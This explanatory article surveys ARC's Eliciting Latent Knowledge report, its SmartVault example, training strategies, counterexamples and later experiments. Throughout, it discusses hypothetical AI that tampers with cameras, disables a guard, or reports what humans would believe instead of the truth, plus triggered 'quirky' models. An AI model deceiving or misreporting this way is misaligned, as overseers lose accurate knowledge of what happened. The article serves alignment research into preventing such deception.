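# Training strategies and counterexamples in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

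## The SmartVault problem and the first training strategy

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report facts that it uses to make predictions but that its outputs do not show. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The report is entirely theoretical. It proposes a way to train an honest model, looks for a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest one, and then tries again with a strategy that avoids the failure. ARC's announcement of the report described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

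### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a great many sensors and actuators, which can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the video the camera will record if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People rate some of these forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast video has the highest predicted rating. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner judges them only by how the room looks at the end.

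This strategy is weak because the search optimises the video rather than the safety of the diamond. Some complicated action sequences may swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and their videos look just as good as those of sequences that stop the thief, or possibly better. Christiano had argued in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, that a fabricated scene can look more attractive than any future the system could really bring about, so a search for attractive videos ends up choosing the fabrication.

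Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them because a capable enough system might defeat them all. A human guard who visits the room is just another sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also consider it dangerous to run a system that searches for ways to fool its owner while the owner keeps adding cameras. Developers could refuse to build such systems, but if the design works very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

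The report's preferred remedy is to ask the predictor what it knows. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its computation must account for the doctoring, since otherwise the forecast would be wrong. An owner who could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. The report deals only with factual questions like this one, which people already understand and which have a clear right answer. It leaves out borderline cases and questions about whether a future is good.

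### The reporter and the baseline strategy

To get answers, developers attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. One can picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then rendering it as video. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state from the first stage and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. It has to learn to do this from examples with correct answers, which nobody can supply in the cases that matter most.

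The baseline strategy is to train on easy cases and hope for the best on hard ones. Developers let a weak AI operate the actuators, so that people can tell what happened from the video and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these episodes, the reporter learns to give the same answers, and the developers then put questions to it about plans that no human can follow. Christiano and colleagues find the hope plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to build up an understanding of the situation, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to translate that understanding into words. (Researchers have since run experiments on whether honesty carries over from easy to hard questions.)

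Eliciting Latent Knowledge also excludes contrived counterexamples. A reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana", would fit suitable training data, but the report assumes that ordinary training methods would eliminate it. Its counterexample instead involves a reporter that training could quite naturally produce.

### One theft, two reporters

To describe that reporter they have to say how the predictor works inside. Their test case supposes that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a probability distribution given its "parents", the variables whose arrows point to it, and together these fix the probability of any complete state of affairs:

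P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

In the predictor's Bayes net, one variable stands for the first part of the video, one for the actions and one for the second part of the video. The other variables can represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions at their actual values, calculates the probabilities of all the other variables, and outputs the probabilities for the second part of the video. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different variables. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the values of their other variables, and use the relevant ones to answer the question.

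Suppose the search finds a plan in which a robber carries off the diamond while the camera feed switches to a recording of the untouched pedestal. The predictor's net has a variable for every point in space, and its value is whatever occupies that point. The value at the pedestal is now "air", and the points that contain diamond are inside the robber's pack. Other variables encode that the camera signal comes from a recording. The human net instead has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

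The good reporter, which the report calls the direct translator, converts one set of variables into the other. It goes through the points in space to find the diamond, checks which value of the human variable covers that position, and sets the variable to "inside a robber's pack". It then answers no when asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

The bad reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part from the predictor, then draws the conclusion a human would draw from them. The pedestal looks undisturbed and the action sequence means nothing to a person, so a person would conclude that the diamond is safe, and the human simulator answers yes. The owner therefore learns nothing beyond what the video already suggested, and the search is again rewarded for tampering with the camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*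 (2026), a paper on training models under different standards of oversight, still uses both reporters' names to frame the problem.

The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" in four kinds of episode.

| Episode | Label in the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, nothing unusual | yes | yes | yes |
| Clumsy theft that people notice | no | no | no |
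| Theft that fools the labeller | yes (wrong) | no | yes |
| Undetectable theft after training | none | no | yes |

If the labellers never make a mistake, the training data contain only the first two kinds of episode, and there the reporters agree. Their training loss, the score that training tries to bring down, is therefore identical. In the simplest version, the loss of a reporter R on n labelled questions is the share that it gets "wrong":

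L(R) = (number of questions where R's answer differs from the human label) / n

The human simulator reproduces the labels by construction, so its loss is 0. The direct translator gives the true answer (as far as the predictor has it), so its loss is the share of questions that the labellers answered wrongly, which is also 0 if the labels are perfect. In that case the data does not favour the honest reporter, and which reporter emerges depends on the biases of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why gradient descent should favour the translator. They do not argue that it would find the simulator, but they reject the baseline because it might.

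### Labelling errors

The third row of the table shows a worse problem. When a theft fools the labeller, the direct translator is penalised for its true answer, while the human simulator copies the mistake and is not penalised. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, explains that after one wrong label, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier traced the difficulty to how labels are produced, in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, a person sees a strawberry on a pedestal, classifies it and presses a button. The training data contain only the button presses, and the most accurate model of those presses includes the person.

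Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a labeller's mistakes learnable when, given everything the model observes, the labeller's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the labeller makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest expected reward is dishonest, because the best policy is to give the labeller's verdict. If the mistakes are random slips, there is no pattern to copy, so honesty may remain the best policy. The original claim was that any human mistake would favour the simulator, and this result narrows it to predictable mistakes. When a theft looks exactly like a safe vault, the human mistake is highly predictable.

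A second theorem covers perfect labels. If the labeller makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy may still produce the simulator, provided that the strategy is indifferent between models that perform equally well in training. This condition matters more than the paper's title suggests, because the theorem does not rule out a strategy that also looks inside the model and prefers one reporter for how it computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the humans share the same variables, so they do not address the problem of translating between the two.

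Christiano and colleagues put labelling errors to one side for most of the report. Perfect labels would still leave the tie, they argue, whereas a strategy that broke the tie in favour of honesty would automatically tolerate a few errors. They sketch several ways to stay within that tolerance:

- Developers need not demand an exact match with human answers. For each answer they can generate an alternative, and charge a loss of 1 only when people judge the first answer unambiguously worse. Arbitrary quirks in how people phrase things then cost the honest reporter nothing.
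- An AI critic can point out how a labeller might have gone wrong. If the labeller becomes unsure and gives no label, little is lost, as long as enough confident labels remain.
- A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Faster learning therefore helps, unless the method that speeds it up itself favours the simulator.
- With a billion examples the error rate may have to fall to about one in a billion. Developers could then search for the few examples that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and relabel those or throw them out.

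None of these breaks the tie, which is why the rest of the report concentrates on the case without errors.

### The builder and the breaker

The argument against the baseline was one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the human might work internally. The builder says what reporter the strategy ought to yield there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could yield instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise the builder has to find another strategy.

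Asking for a detailed failure story can reveal that the story is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story in which an AI simulates the whole world at the level of atoms. This turned out to be impossible because the computer would have had to simulate itself in full detail. He concluded that the difficulty remained in a weaker version, where the AI's model is merely lower-level than ours or alien to us.

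A breaker cannot win just by showing that a reporter gave a poor answer. Christiano and colleagues require three things:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
2. The answer is unambiguously wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake is a clear case. A thief who replaces it atom by atom over many years is not.
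3. The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The stolen diamond meets all three conditions. ARC does not formally define what a model "knows" and relies on human judgment instead. That gap would be serious if the counterexamples were subtle, but there is little to dispute when a predictor's forecast of a video depends on the video being faked and its answer is that the video is real.

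Two further demands make the builder's task hard. A strategy must work in the worst case, however training shapes the model. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. The strategy must also be competitive, meaning that training the honest model must take only slightly more computation than training the same model without the safety measure, and the result must run about as fast and predict about as well. Otherwise developers would have an economic reason to omit the safety measure. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an alignment strategy that meets a standard of this kind.

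Some researchers doubt that the standard is a good guide. In the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later essay on the method, one commenter objected that the game pushes people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter argued that if simple training might go wrong, researchers should run experiments on when it does, not conclude that it has failed. The essay's author replied that the builder can make that argument, and suspected that the fault was a habit of treating every counterexample as decisive. Under ARC's worst-case rule, though, a counterexample is decisive once it is shown to be possible, so the objection is relevant to the report.

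A more specific objection is that neither neural networks nor people reason with Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be much messier, but reply that such a predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work in every case must work in this one. They add that a realistic model would probably do something similar to Bayes-net inference among other things, and that the other simple test cases they tried ran into much the same counterexamples. The counterexample is enough to refute a worst-case strategy, but it doesn't show how often training a real network would produce a human simulator. They also acknowledge that messiness could delay failure until models are larger. As a rough illustration, they suggest that a method that works on pure Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a real model with up to 10¹², because most of that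 model's parameters would not belong to any single net.

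## Strategies that improve the training data

The baseline strategy fails because the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers wherever people can label an episode correctly. An obvious fix is to collect episodes on which the two reporters disagree. Such an episode would have to fool a person who sees only the video and the actions, but someone would need another way to know what happened. Christiano and colleagues propose three ways to obtain such episodes. For each, they describe a new reporter that passes training but still gives false answers afterwards.

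### A human operator who tries to fool observers

The simplest proposal is for a trusted person to operate the SmartVault's actuators by hand and try to deceive observers. The operator then labels the episode. Operators understand their own plans better than observers do, because they start from the effect they want, such as a doctored camera feed, and look for a way to produce it.

Suppose a person could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, given time to look. The operator comes up with numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who suspects tampering happens to think of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that the camera is sound. The operator's label says that it is not. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has understood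 the trick. (Now and then an operator may fool the predictor too, and then the direct translator also loses marks.)

The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that reasons in human concepts, but more thoroughly than any human observer. Ideally it would do perfect inference in the human Bayes net, which amounts to checking for all hundred vulnerabilities, including number 9. Perfect inference takes too much computation. For example, an operator could encrypt a message that an equally clever observer would need exponential time to recover. So the bad reporter does the best inference it can. It will miss some of the operator's tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor will miss those too. If the predictor correctly forecasts an innocent-looking video, it must have worked out which vulnerability the operator used, and the reporter can work that out as well. The direct translator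 then has no advantage on any labelled episode.

The two reporters give different answers when the SmartVault's search finds an attack that depends on physics no human knows. In the report's example, a fact about transistors lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The human Bayes net has no variable for this fact, so even flawless inference in that net would not reveal the attack. The bad reporter therefore answers that nothing is wrong, while the direct translator reports the tampering because the predictor's own variables include it.

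To fail as described, a reporter that has learned to predict operators' labels has to model an operator who hit on the attack by accident and is as surprised as everyone else. One might instead expect it to model someone who knew what the plan was for. Christiano and colleagues grant that luck is not the most likely explanation of the plan, but they still find the failure plausible because the reporter will never have encountered such an improbable event in training. The most likely explanation might also be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now choosing the actions.

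### AI-assisted science

AI systems might help people learn the concepts they lack. The report uses "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment, and describes AI assistants that could speed this up. It relies on existing proposals for training the assistants safely. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants, and trains the next assistants on the combined answer. Both proposals try to break a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. An operator who has learned about the transistors with this help can stage the memory attack and label it correctly. A reporter that uses only the original human concepts will then do badly in training.

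ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these proposals work, which is generous. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. Debate helped the weaker judge more than consultancy did, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Doubts about debate do not help the strategy, because ARC's assumption already favours the builder. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had come to think the most severe difficulties arise even if both succeed.

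The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. Gradient descent built the predictor's Bayes net, whereas people extend theirs only through changes they understand, and there is no particular reason to expect both methods to produce the same knowledge from the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. They imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that predict it, while people know nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

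The new bad reporter therefore uses the best set of concepts that people and their assistants can reach within the compute budget. It answers every training question as well as anyone can judge, but misses any attack that depends on something only the predictor has learned. A builder could try to show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn. ARC accepts that this would undermine the counterexample, but does not see how to show it.

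### Dropping the compute limit

This counterexample depends on ARC's requirement that a strategy be competitive. The post *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects to that requirement. Its author had expected fundamental objections to debate and to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), but found only that they seemed too expensive. The SmartVault is an odd setting for an objection about cost, since the owner of a diamond has little reason to care whether a less honest security system would have been cheaper. The author guessed that ARC cares about cost because it matters in the real world.

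Readers had already raised the issue in response to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for new strategies. They asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved if compute were unlimited. ARC's guess was that AI-assisted science would fail anyway, or at least need a lot more work, but that the counterexamples would be less obvious and stranger. It gave several reasons:

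- Training data would still be finite, and nobody has a scheme for collecting the right data.
- People working with AI assistants might never discover everything that gradient descent discovers, however long they had.
- A goal-directed system might develop inside the model and overtake the assistants.

In another reply, ARC conceded that the science-based strategies feel as if they would work with enough compute, and said this was why the report put so much emphasis on how much compute a strategy needs. It did not expect a very slow worst-case solution to be much easier to find than a fast one, and it said that a method whose only fault was needing too much compute would be major progress. A simpler option for developers willing to accept a less capable model is to train it to predict what people would predict instead of what will happen.

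The objection has some merit, because ARC's clear counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on the compute limit. Without that limit, ARC has only a list of doubts.

### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent finds knowledge more cheaply than science does, people could try to use gradient descent to improve their own beliefs. Christiano proposed a way of doing this in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained a simplified version, based on joint work with Christiano at OpenAI, and gave it the name that the ELK report uses. The method has three steps:

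1. Define the space of changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict, for any proposed change, what forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting it.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

Write Z for a proposed set of beliefs and D for the data, which consists of inputs x with known outcomes y. The search looks for the Z that maximises

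log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the pairs in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that people give to Z before they see the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the outcome y if they took Z for granted. One trained model imitates each of these human judgments, so nobody has to read the whole dataset.

Barnes illustrates the method with people who have to sort photographs of dogs by breed but do not know the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. A network trained directly on the labels may learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky". Here Z is a page of written instructions. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" predicts the known labels no better than the rule about white pixels, but people find it much more plausible, so it gets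 a higher score. The labellers then apply the highest-scoring instructions to the new photographs. Impressive-sounding writing adds little to the score, which depends mostly on how well people predict with the instructions.

In the SmartVault, x is the first part of the video together with the actions, and y is the second part of the video. People adopt the best Z they can find within the compute budget, then use it to operate the building and label what happens. If the search is as efficient as ordinary training, they may learn about the transistors, which they could not have discovered through any feasible programme of science. If they do, the reporter that uses only the best feasible science will fail to match some of their labels.

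Barnes describes the idea as a research proposal with serious open questions, chiefly about what form Z should take. If Z is a long text, it would be hard to search over and might be far too long to read, though debate or amplification might help people find the relevant parts. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words. Barnes can imagine adding diagrams to the dog instructions, but finds it much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about protein folding. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects, but people would have to judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. Christiano and colleagues set these problems aside and ask whether the method would be enough if it worked.

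### Ontology mismatch

Ideally, the search will add knowledge about transistors without changing the concepts "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the beliefs that predict the video best do not include those concepts. The search might also keep the words but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such beliefs could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. They could label only the observations, which the thief has faked.

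Christiano and colleagues think people could still make progress. They imagine aliens who give us the program that simulates our universe, a computer to run it and a renderer that turns the result into video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the program, we could watch it run and look for the parts that correspond to tables and people, which might take only a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once we found it. If people can recognise it, perhaps developers can build the test for it into the training loss.

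ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any Bayes net they might receive, but it doesn't have one. Without it, people still have the baseline strategy's problem that their search might produce the human simulator.

The report uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the correspondence. The standard example is an AI that thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects and fluids. Christiano and colleagues consider such a deep physical mismatch unlikely, and suspect that science would be unusually good at bridging it if it did occur. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, and predict events using unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's internal structures are neither higher nor lower level than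 ours and people would hardly recognise them as concepts. Large language models already contain some structures that researchers can interpret and many that they cannot. ARC was very uncertain, but guessed that ontology identification could account for anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

ARC knows of no earlier account of the problem than *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which deals with an agent that has to carry its goals over from an old model of the world, O₀, to a new one, O₁. The paper proposes finding a function φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. The best φ lets each model simulate the other most closely and makes their predictions about sensory data most alike. Christiano and colleagues believe this proposal has much the same weakness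 as the penalties in their own report.

### When two models must share a concept

More recent theory asks when a translation has to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, or latents, and Bob's may look nothing like Alice's. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. She has it exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

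- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. An approximate example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about another chunk some distance away.

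The conditions are sufficient because the theorem assumes that Bob's latent also mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it explains their whole connection. Bob's latent must therefore determine anything that both X₁ and X₂ reveal, including Λ. The conditions are also necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each one alone, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem.

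A human concept that is a natural latent limits ontology mismatch, because no predictor that meets the theorem's assumptions can discard it, however alien the predictor's other variables are. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist, and the diamond's location in the SmartVault seems unlikely to be one. After a perfect theft, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe, so nobody can determine the diamond's location from it, and redundancy fails if the video is one of the two parts. The theorem also requires the agents to make the same predictions, but the owner needs the AI because it can predict the outcomes of plans when people cannot. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists. That translation could be enormously complicated, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it instead of the human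 simulator.

### Experiments on easy and hard questions

Whether training produces an honest reporter in practice is an empirical question. Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) called for testing whether models trained to be honest on questions people can check stay honest on questions people can't check. To allow such tests, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 "quirky" models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training eight language models on each of twelve datasets. Each quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, when the name is "Bob", the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

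The reporter in these experiments is a probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, where the model's output is false. In training, the correct answer and the model's output match, so a probe could learn to track either. This is a small-scale version of the problem that the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well in training.

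They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a false one (0.5 is chance). On the hard questions, probes trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 and probes trained on Alice's scored 0.87. The best probe transferred from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79, which recovers about 75 per cent of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89 per cent. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the false output. These results support the baseline strategy in ordinary cases. They are weak evidence about ontology mismatch, because the questions concern sums, cities and product reviews, and training had taught the models both Alice's answers and Bob's.

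Later results were less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that earlier datasets were too clean because truth was usually their most prominent feature. They tested probes trained on an easy task (which of two numbers is larger) and methods that use no labels, mainly on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the methods had to judge which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

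Canavan and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation, so methods are more likely to track it instead of truth. On a set of political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. No method was reliable across all their tests. They did not fine-tune the language models, so the results cover only prompting and probes. Still, a human simulator would report what somebody believes, and here those beliefs led the methods away from the truth even though the tests involved no unfamiliar physics.

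### Why ARC looked beyond the data

ARC bases its own conclusion on a simpler argument. Every label comes from some process, whether an observer, an operator, a person with AI assistants or a person who has adopted a new set of beliefs. A reporter that predicts the outcome of that process as well as possible will do as well in training as an honest one. Better labels change which process the reporter has to imitate without penalising imitation.

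The argument's one gap is that imitation might take too much computation. The Alignment Research Center therefore wrote that it "suspected" better data could not solve the problem alone. It thought the most likely exception would be a training loss that is reliably hard to game, perhaps because the AI itself helps to compute it. Without such a loss, training would have to use a loss that depends on how the reporter is built as well as on its answers.

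## Penalties on how the reporter is built

A loss of this kind adds a penalty, or regularizer, to the reporter's score for wrong answers. In the form that Christiano and colleagues use, the total for a reporter R is

total loss(R) = answer error(R) + λ × penalty(R)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty (0.1 in their sample code). The penalty measures something about the reporter's parameters or its computation, so two reporters that give identical answers can have different totals.

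With perfect labels, the direct translator and the human simulator tie on answer error, so minimising the loss selects the one with the lower penalty, however small λ is. Labelling mistakes make this harder. If labellers get a share ε of the questions wrong and the simulator copies every mistake, the translator has the lower total only when

penalty(simulator) − penalty(translator) > ε / λ

With λ = 0.1 and one mistake in a thousand questions, the translator's penalty has to be lower by more than 0.01. Raising λ makes more mistakes tolerable, but it also favours reporters that answer badly and have a low penalty.

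Christiano and colleagues wanted a penalty that is lower for the translator than for the simulator in every possible world. They did not find one, though they think their attempts reduce the number of worlds in which the simulator has the lower penalty.

### Complexity

An honest reporter seems to need less information than a dishonest one. To work out what a person would conclude, the simulator must contain the whole human Bayes net, a procedure for inference in it and a way to read the video out of the predictor. The translator only has to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and it can leave out how the concepts relate to one another. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. The sample code uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters:

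penalty(R) = ‖θ_R‖² = θ₁² + θ₂² + …

Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is the most realistic measure. One alternative is early stopping, which ends training before the reporter can become elaborate. They expect the same counterexample to defeat essentially all such measures.

Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one fixed question. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human net. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could train a more general reporter to agree with it.

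The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human Bayes net, but the translator's size grows with the predictor's, with no obvious limit. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, the translator may need only a short definition of a person. The definition gets longer if the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then fields, and it may eventually be larger than the entire human model. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the growth would have to stop, since the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and the human's could have the same effect.

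The simulator might be even smaller, because the reporter could reuse the model of human behaviour that a good predictor already needs. ARC set this possibility aside because preventing the reuse would not solve the problem. Even a simulator with its own copy of the human model can be simpler than the translator.

### The Game of Life example

To make the comparison precise, the report uses the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and all other cells are dead. These rules are the physics of an imaginary world whose inhabitants see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. They explain changes in these totals with a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally and one of size 13 that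 moves along a row or column.

Each object is really a precise pattern of cells. The object of size 5 is a glider, a pattern that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The predictor knows nothing of objects. It assigns a probability to each possible history h of the whole grid and discards the histories that contradict the observations. When someone asks for the probability that an object is at a certain place and time, the two reporters calculate:

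- Translator: Σₕ P(h) × (1 if h contains the object's cell pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0)
- Simulator: Σₕ P(h) × (the probability an inhabitant would give after seeing the totals that h produces)

Suppose in some history a machine produces the same totals a glider would, but there is no glider. The translator adds nothing to its answer for that history, while the simulator adds nearly the history's full probability.

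The translator has to store the cell pattern of every object, so its storage grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A glider has only five cells, but a large object might have a million. The simulator stores the inhabitants' rules about objects, and its rule for the large object might still be as short as "moves along a row at speed 2". Christiano and colleagues assume that these rules grow more slowly than the patterns. If so, the simulator is the simpler program when the objects are large enough.

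ARC later returned to this world in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. Here scientists have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. By chance, B should fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps, but it does so on 0.01 per cent. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors. ARC first proposed looking for the simplest argument that explains most of this correlation in the predictor's output. Ideally, that argument would involve gliders and leave out rarer causes. ARC thought this worked better than other ways of regularizing a reporter, though not always, and turned to other methods.

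Collecting more data of the same kind would probably not make the complexity penalty work. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models learning as an attempt to minimise the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. The theory predicts that with more data, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the better fit saves more bits than the extra complexity adds. Networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. The experiment did not involve reporters, but the same trade-off suggests that if the simulator already fits every label, a more complex translator saves no bits, however many labels there are.

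### Computation time

A large reporter might still be fast. The simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator may only need to look up the answer in the predictor's variables. Developers could therefore penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. They would calculate this time from the reporter's architecture and the input, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

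This penalty seems at first to fail for the same reason as the complexity penalty. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to process many of them to answer almost any question. In the Game of Life, it has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, which can take longer than the simulator's inference when the object is large.

That comparison assumes that the simulator's inference takes a fixed amount of computation, which may not be true. The simulator can only approximate perfect inference, and its answers improve with more computation. The predictor has already done its own inference to forecast the video, and the translator can reuse the results. The amount of computation this avoids may grow as the AI grows, which could give the translator a lasting advantage.

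The outcome depends on the training questions. If modest inference is enough to answer all of them, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator needs more as the predictor grows. Making the questions as hard as possible may not help, since the translator could also fail on an encrypted message. Developers need questions that the predictor has already solved but that the simulator can answer only with a lot of work. Translation must also save more time, relative to what it requires, than any other shortcut that training could add to the simulator.

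Christiano and colleagues wrote that the counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it, because they could not rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) told entrants to assume that a human questioner cannot think of hard enough questions, but conceded that the designer of an algorithm might find a trick for generating them. ARC would also accept a lowest-loss reporter that merely contained the translation as one of its parts, since that might already solve the hardest part of the problem.

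Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was more sceptical in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A strong enough penalty on time produces a lookup table that stores the answers to the training questions and is useless for any others. A commenter pointed out that for some very simple functions a table is not the fastest solution, but Hubinger considered it a mild assumption that realistic tasks are harder than that. To avoid the table, developers need to penalise size as well:

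total loss(R) = answer error(R) + λ₁ × time(R) + λ₂ × size(R)

When the answer errors are equal, the translator wins only if

λ₁ × (time it saves) > λ₂ × (its extra size)

In the worst case, nothing limits the translator's extra size, so the complexity counterexample applies again. Hubinger had found many terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity term. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022*, a review of this line of work, likewise concludes that training could produce the simulator unless developers balance the terms very carefully.

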